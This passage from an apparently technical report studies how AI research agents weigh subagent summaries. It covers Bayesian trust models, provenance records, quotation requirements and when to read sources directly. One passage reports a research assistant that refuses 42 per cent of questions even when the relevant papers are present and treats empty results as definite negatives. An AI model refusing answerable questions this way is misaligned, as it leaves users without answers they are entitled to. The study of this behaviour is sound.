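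Merdes and colleagues point out that the randomizer only represents the hearer's ignorance of how an unreliable report comes about. Real intermediaries don't answer at random, but the hearer can assume only that an unreliable report has no connection with the truth.

Let ρ be the probability that the reporter is reliable and *a* the probability that it says yes when it is not. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give a formula from which it follows that the likelihood ratio of a single "yes" is

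(ρ + (1 − ρ)*a*) / ((1 − ρ)*a*).

An agent that relies on an intermediary can be misled by an error in the page or by an error in the intermediary's report of it. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5. The page's answer is yes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The intermediary reports that answer correctly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise reports yes or no at random, so ρ = 0.7 and *a* = 0.5.

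If the page says yes, the intermediary says yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the page says no, it says yes with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance of a "yes" is therefore

- 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78 if the claim is true;
- 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.22 if it is false.

Starting from even odds, the agent should end at 0.78. Had it read the page correctly for itself, it would have reached 0.90.

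An agent that has to choose between "yes" and "no" will answer "yes" whether its belief in a claim is 0.78 or 0.99, so adoption rates can't show whether agents believe reports too strongly. The difference should appear in how firmly an agent states the claim, which is why the scarcity of warnings is at least as worrying as the adoption rates.

### When a report conflicts with what the agent knows

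A surprising report is evidence about the reporter as well as about the page. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a paper describes the Transformer as using convolution, and an intermediary that is reliable 70 per cent of the time reports that it does. The probability that the paper says so rises to 23 per cent, while the probability that the intermediary was reliable on this occasion falls from 70 to 19 per cent. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in a source along with their belief in a claim, and their results support Bovens and Hartmann's model.

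If the intermediary were reliable 99 per cent of the time, the same report should raise the agent's probability for the claim from 0.05 to 0.91, and the agent could reasonably adopt it. If the agent had started at 0.001, which seems more appropriate for such a famous paper, the report should raise the probability only to 0.17.

Whether an override is a mistake therefore depends on how sure the agent was and how often the tool is wrong. Yang and colleagues count an item as known if the agent gets it right in two of three attempts, so the agent may still have considerable doubt about it. Some overrides may have been sensible responses to a normally accurate tool. This is a weaker justification in the runs where the model had worked out the correct value itself.

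### Two reports from one page

To be more certain, an agent might ask a second intermediary to read the same page. If both give the same answer, the evidence is stronger, because two separate misreadings are less likely than one. But if the page is wrong, both will repeat its error.

If the two intermediaries make mistakes independently, both answer yes with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 when the page supports the claim and 0.15² = 0.0225 when the page contradicts it. The probability of two yeses is therefore 0.6525 if the claim is true and 0.0925 if it is false, so an agent that receives two yeses should believe the claim with probability 0.88.

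An agent that treated the reports as independent sources would instead calculate 0.78² / (0.78² + 0.22²), or about 0.93. That is more than the 0.90 that a perfect reader could justify from the page. The formula from Haenni and Hartmann assumes that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one report tells us nothing more about another. Two readings of one page violate this assumption, because a "yes" from the first reader makes it more likely that the page says yes, and therefore more likely that the second reader will say yes too.

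The next table shows how the mistake grows. In the middle column, whatever makes the intermediary unreliable, such as a poorly converted table, affects every reading of the page, but the intermediary's guesses still vary between readings.

| Number of reports, all "yes" | One page, independent misreadings | One page, shared cause of misreading | Separate, independent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
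| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

Repeated readings of one page cannot justify a belief above 0.90, however many there are. If the intermediary makes the same misreading every time, even the values in the middle column are too high, and the belief should stay at 0.78. In the subagent test, a repeated request returned identical text, so the second report added no evidence. An orchestrator that sends out the same task twice can easily count the two reports as independent evidence, and a research agent can do the same with two articles based on one press release.

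Varied evidence is not always better, however. Landes (2021) cites several Bayesian models in which less varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than more varied evidence does. One reason is that consistent results from a single source can increase our trust in it. In the example here, greater trust in the intermediary moves the agent's belief toward 0.90 but not past it.

### A reporter that leans towards yes

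So far, we have assumed that an unreliable intermediary is equally likely to say yes or no. A leading request may make it say yes more often, which we can model by raising *a*.

| Chance of "yes" when unreliable (*a*) | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The intermediary still reads the page correctly 70 per cent of the time in every row. As *a* rises, a "yes" becomes weaker evidence and a "no" becomes stronger, as with a newspaper that has a known slant. At *a* = 1, a "no" can come only from a correct reading, so it is as strong as evidence from the page itself. An agent that asked for evidence in favour of a claim should therefore pay particular attention to a report that the page is against it.

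The overall error rate would not reveal this bias. When half the pages say yes and half say no, the intermediary is wrong 15 per cent of the time in all three rows. At *a* = 0.5, it is wrong equally often on both kinds of page. At *a* = 1, it makes no errors on pages that say yes and gets 30 per cent of the others wrong.

### Learning the error rate by spot checks

The numbers in these examples are invented, and an agent usually doesn't know the real ones. It could estimate them by choosing some reports at random and comparing them with their sources, but it would need many checks to rule out even a modest error rate. An intermediary that is wrong 26 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of passing ten checks in a row. The error rate that gives the same chance of passing is 9.5 per cent for 30 checks and 1 per cent for about 300.

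An agent working on a single question can't measure how often an intermediary makes errors, but a developer can, by checking its reports against their sources. The results would serve every later session that uses the same intermediary. The developer should tally errors separately for pages that say yes and pages that say no, to reveal a bias, and also for different kinds of material, because the results in KEEP-Bench were uneven across them. The checker has to look for what each report left out of the source as well as confirm what it contains.

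To estimate an intermediary's error rate, an agent must check a random sample of its reports. An agent that checks only surprising reports will find the errors that contradict its expectations and miss those that agree with them. The "verify" instruction works this way, so it may be good for catching mistakes, but the errors it catches are a poor basis for the estimate.

When no one can check the source, agreement between reporters can partly substitute for checking. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score web sources by how often they agree with one another on specific claims. They then subtract how often the same sources agree when the claims are mismatched, for example when one source's answer about claim 3 is compared with another's about claim 7. A source that says yes to everything agrees just as often on mismatched claims, so its expected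 score is zero.

A developer could use the same method to compare intermediaries that read the same pages. The method assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful if they run on the same model. Two intermediaries that make the same errors would agree, and both would score well.

Knowing the error rate helps only if the agent uses it. The weak response to reliability scores suggests that writing "this tool is right 85 per cent of the time" in a prompt would not be enough. Training could teach agents to weigh reports properly, but it seldom measures the effect of individual reports. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found only one method among 84 selected works and systems that explicitly estimates how much difference a particular message made. Without such an estimate, an orchestrator that fails because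 of one bad report learns that the attempt failed but gets little indication of which report was responsible.

### The cost of too much distrust

Agents can learn from a partner's record when one is available. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by making agents pay to check each other's work. Four agents each solved one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escaped when one of them submitted the right four-part password. Checking a teammate's puzzle cost a coin. A wrong password killed the agent that submitted it, and if nobody submitted a password, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

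When the scripted partner was always right, the four more capable models learned to check less. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game, compared with 4.9 when it had no memory of earlier games, and GPT-5.1 made 0.4 instead of 2.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, making 5.7 instead of 6.2. It earned the fewest coins in every condition. In the games with partner errors, 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password.

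The timing of a partner's errors affected how much the models checked it. After two consecutive errors by the partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at that partner. When the two errors were several games apart, it aimed 24 per cent at the partner, about the same as after no errors. An agent estimating a fixed error rate would treat the two records alike. A run of errors could reasonably suggest that something had broken, but the spread-out record contained the more recent error.

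Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. The result depends on rules that severely penalize delay, and a research agent usually faces no such penalty for taking an extra minute. But distrust has a downside even without such rules, as the results with the "compare" instruction showed.

That instruction reduced the share of subagent summaries with a true headline claim by about 4.5 points when the reports were accurate. When the reports' headline claims were false, it reduced the share of summaries that repeated them by about 9.8 points. If losing a true claim is as bad as repeating a false one, the instruction is worth using only when more than about 31 per cent of reports have a false headline claim. If only 5 per cent do, the instruction is worth using only if repeating a false claim is at least about nine times as bad as losing a true one.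 It may well be that bad when the claim is about a drug dose, but probably not when it is about the plot of a novel.

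## How can reports be made traceable and less lossy?

To check a report it doubts, an agent needs to know at least which passage each claim came from and what the request asked for. Developers can also change what the intermediary has to return so that the report omits less.

### A record for every claim

A provenance record shows which source, passage and processing steps a claim came from. Suppose a farm adviser's agent receives the sentence "The fertiliser raised yields by 12 per cent on irrigated plots." A record for that claim might look like this:

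| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Web address of the trial page, fetched on 3 December 2026, with a saved copy |
| Passage | "In 2019, the fertiliser appeared to raise yields on 40 irrigated plots by about 12 per cent" |
| Request | "Find evidence that the fertiliser raises wheat yields" |
| Intermediary | Name and version of the model, and its full prompt |
| Text received | First 50,000 of 68,000 characters |
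| Failed to load | A table of results by plot |

Comparing the report with the passage shows that the intermediary dropped the year and the word "appeared". The request asked only for supporting evidence, so the lack of negative results in the report isn't evidence that there were none. The page may name its funder in the last 18,000 characters, which the intermediary never received. If a second subagent reports the same figure, a matching address shows that both read the same page, so their agreement adds little. The date and the saved copy matter because web pages change. A reader still can't tell from the record whether the trial was well run.

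Developers can use an existing standard, PROV, to record how a summary was made. Published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013, PROV describes an item's history in terms of entities, activities and agents, such as a page, a summarising step and the model that carried it out.

Some research agents already keep part of such a record. In *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026), a planning model sets search tasks and a reading model extracts findings from each page. Every stored finding has a quotation, a one-sentence answer, the page's address, the search task, and the criterion it addresses. The search task and criterion link a claim to the question that produced it, which an ordinary citation does not do.

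The Leipzig research assistant that Fischer and colleagues built stores each claim's value and unit in separate fields, so ordinary code can compare figures from different papers and flag disagreements. Each citation also records whether the system read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. Without this record, a document that cites 100 sources looks equally well researched whether the system read all of them or only 30.

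Gaps in a record can mislead the people who evaluate a system as well as its users. The Leipzig group compared its assistant with a simple system that answers from five retrieved documents, measuring how many claims in each answer were supported by the text the system had retrieved. In the first runs, the assistant's advantage was only one or two percentage points. The log had left out passages from two of the assistant's tools, so the judge checked the assistant's claims against a fraction of the text it had retrieved. When the log was complete, the advantage was 26 points with one model and 34 with another.

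Showing the record to an agent may not be enough, since in tests by Yang and colleagues, reliability labels barely changed what agents believed. Having code act on some of the fields would be safer. For example, the code could stop an agent from concluding that a page doesn't mention something when the page was too long to fit.

### How the trail gets lost

An orchestrator that merges ten findings into a paragraph with three links at the end may keep every source, but readers can no longer tell which link supports which statement or what the subagents had asked. Fischer and colleagues identify three steps in their own system where meaning can shift: from quotation to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. Their remedy is to have the writing model work from the original quotations instead of paraphrases of paraphrases.

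VeriTrace stores its records outside the text that models pass to one another. The model that writes a section receives only the quotations assigned to it, and a filter deletes any citation number outside that set.

One of its runs, on how the world's wealthiest governments invest, shows why quotations need to accompany the findings. When the planner ended the search, it described the rule Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses to exclude coal companies as qualitative. Yet the finished report gave a threshold of 30 per cent of revenue, citing the fund's own guidelines. Zhao and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. The planner sees condensed findings without quotations, while the writer sees the quotations, so the figure was probably lost when the findings were condensed.

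A cited page may not support the claim it is cited for. According to Fischer and colleagues, a framework called CiteTracer separates whether a cited source exists from whether it supports the claim. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked reports by four research agents, claim by claim, against the pages the reports cited. In first drafts, the pages supported 63 to 83 per cent of the claims with citations, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Counting claims without citations as unsupported lowered the range to 29 to 65 per cent.

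Revision usually made the citations worse. After the simplest request, to reflect on the report and revise it, the share of cited claims with support fell by 56 to 67 percentage points for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, but by no more than 6 for another agent, DR Tulu. When asked to change only the formatting, the five agents in this part of the study still dropped or weakened 14 to 28 per cent of the points they had previously covered. Neither better prompts nor a dedicated revising subagent solved the problem. Developers should therefore check citations again after every rewrite, even if they only asked for formatting changes.

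### Requiring a quotation

VeriTrace's reader must support each finding with 200 to 500 characters copied exactly from the page, and must drop any finding it can't support this way. For a table, it copies the whole row and the column headings. The Leipzig assistant's reader must likewise quote a supporting sentence or return "not found".

When a report quotes a source, wording that the source doesn't contain is easy to catch, because code can search the saved page for the quoted words without using a model. That check would have caught Perplexity's "drastic pay reductions", which did not appear in the BBC's article.

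Neither project shows how much the quotation rule helps. Zhao and colleagues removed several parts of VeriTrace one at a time but always kept the rule. The Leipzig group introduced its quoting reader together with full-text reading, so the gain in accuracy reflects both changes.

The rule doesn't guarantee good citations. VeriTrace's citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the statement beside them, was 68 per cent with one set of models and 73 per cent with another. This shows that a system can store an exact quotation and still attach it to a sentence it doesn't support. OpenAI's and Google's research agents scored 75 and 78 per cent on the same benchmark, but the systems use different models, so the comparison doesn't show that quoting is harmful.

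The way VeriTrace plans a section may be partly responsible. The planning model attaches two to five records to each claim, but it is given only the records' numbers and the criteria they address, not the quotations. It therefore has to guess from the criteria whether a passage supports the claim. Requiring at least two records may also lead it to add one that doesn't fit.

A model can also misread a sentence it has quoted correctly. Fischer and colleagues found this in about 9 per cent of their reader's answers. VeriTrace uses a separate model to check each answer against its quotation and correct any mismatch, which should catch some misreadings. But that model isn't given the page. If the quotation is the sentence about the irrigated plots and the next sentence reports no change on the dry ones, an answer that omits the dry plots will still match its quotation and pass the check.

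The quotation can also come from the wrong document. A model that doesn't know a paper's DOI, the standard identifier for a publication, may make up a plausible one. If the made-up DOI belongs to another paper, the reader will quote that paper accurately and every check on the quotation will succeed. The Leipzig assistant therefore accepts titles as well as DOIs, and logs any DOI that appears in neither the user's message nor an earlier search result.

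Short limits on quotations make all this harder. Suppose the page had put both results in one sentence: "In 2019, the fertiliser appeared to raise yields on 40 irrigated plots by about 12 per cent, but yields on dry plots did not change." That sentence has 132 characters, seven over the limit in the WebFetch template that Shilkov recorded. A shortened quotation would naturally stop after "12 per cent", leaving out the result for dry plots. VeriTrace's limits leave room for the whole sentence and usually for one or two around it.

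It may be better to keep long lists of figures out of the main model. When the Leipzig assistant extracts data from a paper, the main model receives five sample rows and a reference to the stored table. The model can describe the data and pass the reference to another tool, but it can't miscopy the other values because it never receives them.

### Findings that nobody asked for

A quotation shows where a reported fact came from, but an omitted fact has no quotation. VeriTrace addresses this by giving its reader a second task. After answering the planner's criteria, the reader must look for useful material that they didn't cover:

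- facts that contradict or qualify the planner's assumptions;
- important people, organisations or relationships that the planner didn't ask about;
- events that change the picture;
- leads worth following.

The reader uses a separate field only for facts that help answer the user's original question but that no criterion covers, and it gives evidence for each one. This makes the reader less likely to leave out facts the planner didn't expect.

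In the run about wealthy governments, the planner first asked for a ranking of countries. The reader added that state pension funds may be larger than national wealth funds and that shell companies distort figures for national output. The planner had not asked for either fact, but both are relevant to what it means to call a government wealthy.

Requiring subagents to report contradictions could help catch wrong details that orchestrators add to their requests. For example, a subagent's report should then mention that *The Calamity Club* is a novel, not a film. When a finding overturns an assumption, VeriTrace's planner can also rewrite later tasks that depended on it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a company turns out to have been bought by another, so the planner replaces questions about its independent strategy with questions about its role within the new owner.

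The full system scored 52.6 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions on which a score of 50 means a report is as good as an expert's. The best of three rivals using the same main model scored 50.8. The gap was wider for quality of analysis, at 56.1 against 51.3.

The closest test of the second task removed it along with the scores for page quality and the rules for choosing the next search. The overall score fell by about 2 points, and the system made 22 per cent more searches. Removing any of the three parts could have caused these changes, so a developer who wants to know whether the second task improves results enough to justify the tokens it uses would have to remove it alone.

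### Explaining why there is no answer

"Nothing found" can mean that a page contains no answer or that the attempt to read it failed. The Leipzig reader returns a different outcome for each case.

| Outcome | What happened | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | The reader processed the document and found no answer | Treats the answer as absent |
| Extraction failed | The document exists, but the software could not read it | Logs it for another attempt |
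| Ambiguous | The reference matched several documents | Asks which one, and may not pick the top match |
| Out of scope | The document lies outside the part of the collection being searched | Tells the user that a wider search would reach it |
| Not obtainable | The collection lacks the document, and the system cannot download it | Logs the gap |

Only the first outcome is evidence about what the document contains. An agent that receives just "nothing found" would have to weigh how likely each of the five outcomes is.

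To test whether the assistant recognises missing evidence, Fischer and colleagues asked it 50 questions twice, once with the relevant papers in the collection and once after removing them. They turned off web access so that it couldn't find the papers elsewhere. The rate of correct refusals rose from 0.200 to 0.667 after an upgrade that added explicit detection of missing documents, though other changes may have contributed. With the papers removed, the final version declined 80 to 89 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly when they were present.

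The assistant also declined many questions that it should have been able to answer. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, it refused 92 per cent of questions when the papers were missing and 42 per cent when they were there, so a refusal was about 2.2 times as likely when the papers were missing. After a refusal, a user who had given even odds that the paper was missing should raise that probability only to 0.69. These refusals include failures to find the right paper as well as failures to read it, so "not found" from the reader alone may be stronger evidence. But the system goes too far in treating it as a definite negative.

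The assistant's search tool has another safeguard against misleading empty results. When a user searches only part of the collection, the tool also gives the number of matches in the whole collection. A user who sees zero matches in that part but twelve overall won't conclude that nobody has studied the subject.

### A separate reader for each document

So far, the intermediary has read one page at a time. If it reads several together, some of them may contribute nothing to the summary. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, designed a system for yes-or-no questions on which documents disagree, such as whether law school is worth the cost. It works like a panel discussion:

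1. A planning step picks a few topics, such as tuition and jobs.
2. For each topic, a moderator model chooses the relevant documents and writes a question suited to each one.
3. A separate model call for each document retrieves the three most relevant passages and lists facts that support "yes" and facts that support "no".
4. The system collects these facts in an outline, with their documents and the questions that produced them, and writes the summary from it.

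The team tested the system with a 2023 version of GPT-4. On 183 debate questions with about ten documents each, its summaries cited 87 per cent of the documents. Putting every document into one prompt produced summaries that cited 59 per cent, and summarising each document with the same question and then merging the results raised this to 79 per cent. The difference was larger within individual paragraphs, where the system cited 61 per cent of the documents on average and the best alternative method cited 47 per cent.

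Most of the benefit came from reading the documents separately, which makes this the best choice for a developer who can adopt only one of these ideas. On a second set of questions, the outline covered 79.1 per cent of the documents for each topic. Coverage fell to 47.4 per cent when one prompt handled the passages from all the documents together, but only to 77.4 per cent when the moderator stopped tailoring its questions. Taking responses from every document, instead of only those the moderator chose, raised coverage to 84.8 per cent, but each document then contributed fewer facts.

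Coverage here counts every document the summary cites, even if the summary uses only a trivial point from it. Balance is also measured from citations, by how many of the cited documents favour each answer. Balepur and colleagues also asked people to rate the summaries, and the raters found them more balanced than those of three rival systems and about as readable.

A summary can represent every document without weighing the evidence. The team used only questions on which both answers are equally valid, and excluded questions such as whether the Earth is flat. If nine sound trials found that the fertiliser works and one poor trial found that it doesn't, a summary that gives equal space to "yes" and "no" would mislead. The agent would also need to know how many trials there were and how good each one was.

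### Summaries written before the question arrives

*Chain of Summaries* (Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech, 2025) proposes writing one general summary of a page for every later agent to use. A leading request can't distort this summary because it exists before any agent makes a request. The difficulty is anticipating what those agents will want to know.

One method starts with an ordinary summary. A model then writes questions and answers based on the full page and checks which questions the summary can't answer. It revises the summary to cover one or more of them and repeats the process, usually ten times. Finally, the system tests all the revised versions on a fresh set of questions and keeps the best.

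On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 with these summaries, 0.73 with an ordinary summary and 0.76 with the full page. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and 1 is a perfect match. The summaries were about 170 tokens long, while the pages were more than 11,000. On SQuAD, where the answers depend more on the details of a passage, the method didn't help this model. Both kinds of summary scored 0.27, and the full page scored 0.28.

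The advantage over the full page on TriviaQA may not extend beyond famous subjects. The comparison didn't include a model with no page, so it is unclear how many answers came from the model's memory.

Revising a summary repeatedly seems to improve it. With Llama 3.2 3B and questions written by people, an ordinary summary scored 0.52. Five rounds of revision with ten questions each raised the score to 0.60, while one round with all 50 lowered it to 0.49. Ten rounds with one question each scored highest, at 0.64. But more rounds produce more versions to choose from, so part of the gain may come from picking the best one. Brach and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of revision.

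The method uses about 133,000 tokens to summarize a 10,000-token page. Reading the summary instead of the full page then saves about 9,830 tokens per question, so the method reduces total token use after about 14 questions. That could suit the documentation of a popular software library, but not a page that an agent will visit once.

The quality of the summary depends on which questions the model thinks of. The model asked who created Sherlock Holmes and when he first appeared, while a person asked who Moriarty's second in command was. If the model never asks about dry land, the fertiliser summary may omit it for every agent that uses the page. Summaries written for a known goal did much better in GACC-Bench, so a general summary works better as a first look than as a replacement for asking a specific question.

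### A better request

An agent can apply several of these ideas without any new software, by changing its request. "Find evidence that the fertiliser raises wheat yields" could become:

> What does this page report about the fertiliser's effect on wheat yields (increase, decrease or no change)? State how many trials or comparisons it describes and how many had each result. For each result, quote the full sentence that reports it, and give the sample size and conditions such as watering and soil. Include anything else on the page that affects how far to trust or apply these results. State whether the page covers dry land, side effects and funding. If the text is incomplete, say where it stops.

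The first sentence no longer names the expected answer. The count lets the agent tell whether a positive trial was the only trial or one of ten. The request for anything else copies VeriTrace's second task and is the part most likely to bring up a problem the agent hadn't thought of.

The list of dry land, side effects and funding makes omissions easier to interpret. An intermediary would struggle to say what a page does not cover without such a list, because any page leaves out almost everything. When the request names specific items, the intermediary has to look for each one, so "the page does not mention funding" is evidence about the page.

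The last sentence works only if the intermediary's input shows that the text is incomplete. Strands marks where it cuts text, but a tool that doesn't would have to indicate the cut some other way. The tool's template may also override parts of the request, for instance by requiring a concise answer or short quotations.

No one seems to have tested this exact wording. Intermediaries in KEEP-Bench still dropped conditions when their prompts warned them not to, and the instruction to look for contrary evidence helped some of Xiao and Yu's agents and hurt another. The new request will also produce a longer report, perhaps 200 or 300 tokens instead of 30. The extra length would be wasted on a version number, but it is worthwhile if an agent advising a farmer with dry fields learns that the trial found no benefit there.

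## When should an agent read the source itself?

However well an agent words its request, it still gets another model's reading of the page. Opening the page takes tokens and time, so the agent must judge whether the text is likely to change what it does. The expected improvement in a decision from getting more information is called the value of information, and we can calculate it for an agent that has received a report.

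### What reading the page is worth

In the earlier example, one "yes" from a partly reliable intermediary raised an agent's belief in a claim from 0.50 to 0.78. Suppose the claim is that a fertiliser works on a farmer's land, and the agent must decide whether to recommend it. Recommending it gains 1 if the claim is true and loses *c* if it is false, while not recommending it gives 0.

If the agent relies on the report, recommending the fertiliser is worth 0.78 − 0.22*c* on average, so the agent should not recommend it when that value is negative.

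Now suppose the agent can read the page without error. After the intermediary's "yes", there is a 0.85 chance that the page says yes too, which would raise the agent's belief to 0.90. There is a 0.15 chance that the page says no, which would lower it to 0.10, and the agent would then make no recommendation. With reading, the agent can therefore expect 0.85 × (0.90 − 0.10*c*). The value of reading is the difference between the two plans:

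- If a mistake costs 0.2, reading is worth 0.748 − 0.736, or about 0.01.
- If a mistake costs 1, it is worth 0.68 − 0.56 = 0.12.
- If a mistake costs 4, it is worth 0.425 − 0, or about 0.43. Acting on the report alone would lose 0.10 on average, so without reading the agent should not act.

The agent then subtracts a penalty for reading the page. If that penalty is 0.05, reading isn't worthwhile when the loss from a mistake is 0.2, but it gives a net gain of 0.07 when the loss is 1 and about 0.38 when the loss is 4.

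Higher stakes do not always make reading the source more valuable. In this example, the value of reading peaks at 0.46, when the loss from a mistake is about 3.5, and falls to zero when the loss is 9. Even if the page supports the claim, there is a 10 per cent chance that the claim is false. With a loss of 9, that risk is too high for any answer from the page to justify a recommendation, so the agent would need better evidence from another source.

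*Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives list prices for Claude Opus 4.8 of $5 per million tokens of new input and $0.50 per million for input cached from an earlier call. At these prices, a 25,000-token documentation page costs 12.5 cents to read once, plus 1.25 cents for every later step in which it stays in the context. If a good recommendation is worth $10 and a bad one costs $2, reading the page is worth 12 cents, slightly less than it costs. If a bad one costs $10, reading the page is worth $1.20.

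The next table applies the same calculation to other reports, on the assumption that two intermediaries misread a page independently. The last two rows describe an intermediary that received a leading request and answers yes whenever it fails to read the page correctly.

| What the agent has received | Mistake costs 0.2 | Mistake costs 1 | Mistake costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
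| One "no" | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Two "yes" reports | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One "yes" and one "no" | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| "Yes" after a leading request | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| "No" after a leading request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss from a mistake is 1, reading the source is worth more than three times as much after conflicting reports as after a single "yes", and it is worth very little after two reports that agree. The agent doesn't need to check a "no" to a leading request, because this intermediary returns "no" only when it has read the page correctly.

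### What full documents add

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do better when they can open whole documents. It used 830 questions whose answers are hard to find and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. In one comparison, agents also had a tool that returned a full document.

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42 to 43.61 per cent with this tool, and it opened 1.85 documents per question. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose only from 10.36 to 11.69 per cent. It opened a document about once every four questions, so it had little chance to benefit.

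Qwen could use the evidence when it had it. When the researchers put all the supporting documents in the prompt, it answered 83.25 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 93.49 per cent for GPT-4.1. Its main weakness was in searching and deciding what to open.

The eight-point gain from full text is measured against reading only the opening of each document, so it does not show how much an agent loses by relying on a summary written for the question. For 86.5 per cent of questions, the answer appeared in the first 512 tokens of at least one document. Full text might help more in a collection where answers usually appear later in the documents.

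*JevGPT* (2026) reports a test on 415 of the same questions with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Adding a component that located evidence within documents and read the surrounding text improved accuracy and reduced the number of searches, but raised the cost. Better search and a component that proactively looked for evidence each improved accuracy more than this component did.

### When summaries do as well or better

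If reading full text used no resources, these results would favour reading everything, but a fairer test gives the raw text and the summary similar budgets. The closest comparisons come from agents that shorten their own working history, including the results of earlier tool calls. Their summaries do not answer a particular request, but the choice between original text and a shorter version is the same.

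In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on 100 software repair tasks, three times each. One method deleted old tool results and kept recent ones word for word. Another replaced the whole history with a summary. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| How the agent handled its history | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
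|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 53.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| Deleted old tool results | 53.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 |
| Summarised everything | 42.0 | 52.7 | 28.3 |
| Deleted old tool results, then summarised | 52.0 | 54.3 | 36.3 |

With Qwen, deleting old results and summarising used almost the same number of tokens (57 and 59 per cent of the full history), but the success rate was nearly 12 points higher with deleting. With Devstral, the two methods did about equally well. Deleting old results may do little harm in this kind of work because the code is still on disk and the agent can reopen files. On a second set of tasks, done at the command line, where earlier observations may be harder to recover, 11 of the 12 ways of shortening Qwen's history lowered its success rate by 5 to 13 points.

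Satish and colleagues also found that using fewer tokens does not always save much money. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. A summary rewrites the history, so the agent pays full price again for what follows. Summarising with Qwen used 59 per cent as many tokens as keeping everything but cost 93 per cent as much.

Summaries clearly improved results in *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), where agents filled in expense reports. An agent that kept its full history completed 71.0 per cent of them. Keeping only the last five tool calls raised this to 79.0 per cent, and adding a short summary of earlier progress raised it to 91.6 per cent while using only 3.4 per cent more tokens. The full history contained a lot of outdated text because the old tool results were snapshots of a form that had since changed. A web page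 the agent has just opened does not have this problem.

A good summariser can also save enough money to justify a small loss in accuracy. In *SUMONE* (2026), an agent with the full history scored 0.52 on a set of research questions. With summaries from a small model trained for the job, it scored 0.48 at 22 per cent of the cost. It scored 0.44 when it wrote its own summaries, so the quality of the summariser mattered too.

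In one commercial test, checked summaries did better than the original documents. Lee and colleagues tried their method of checking summaries against company filings, described below, in a product that forecasts share returns. Compared with the full filings, the checked summaries improved the correlation between forecasts and actual returns by 8.3 per cent and used over 90 per cent fewer tokens. Ordinary summaries made the forecasts worse. Only relative changes are available, so it is hard to tell how much the improvement matters in practice.

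A long text can also make it harder for a model to use the relevant part. Models seem to work well with one relevant document. In GACC-Bench, DeepSeek answered 99 per cent of questions from the uncompressed source. Irrelevant documents are more of a problem. In an early version of the Leipzig research assistant, Fischer and colleagues put the top five search results before every question, and accuracy was lower than with no documents. The fixed selection often lacked the answer, and it made the model less likely to draw on knowledge from its training.

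In *Parthenon Law* (2026), performance on legal tasks also fell as the amount of source text grew, although larger cases may be harder anyway. Giving GPT-5.4-mini a stored summary of each document did not help. Performance dropped most on tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, when the model relied on the summary instead of using it to find the right passage in the original document.

### Between the summary and the whole page

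An agent can often get most of the benefit of a source without reading all of it, for example by opening only the passage that a report points to. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes agents that use section headings and 25-token snippets selected for the question to choose which section of a document to open. Removing the snippets lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points. A query-conditioned extract is therefore useful for finding a passage, even if the extract is too short to replace it.

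With any extract, the agent may miss a caveat elsewhere on the page, and some tools try to make this less likely. *A-RAG* (2026) tells the agent that search snippets are not enough to answer from, and that it should read the neighbouring chunks if a passage seems incomplete. In *DocAtlas* (2026), the agent can also follow a reference to another page or go back for something its notes list as unresolved.

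Code can filter a page before the agent reads it, as in the newer version of Anthropic's fetch tool for developers. This works well for a table of prices or a list of dates, because the code can pick out every matching row and copy the values exactly. It works less well for caveats, because the agent has to guess their wording. A search for "dry" would miss a sentence about "rain-fed plots", and the agent would see no sign that anything was left out.

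Another option is to save the full text in a file and put only a summary and a pointer in the context. The file takes little storage, and a later agent with a different question can return to the original. The Leipzig assistant works similarly, in that its reading tool returns a short, labelled result and the full document remains available. The risk is that no agent ever opens the file. *Parthenon Law* and Qwen's rare use of the document tool in BrowseComp-Plus both suggest that access alone is not enough.

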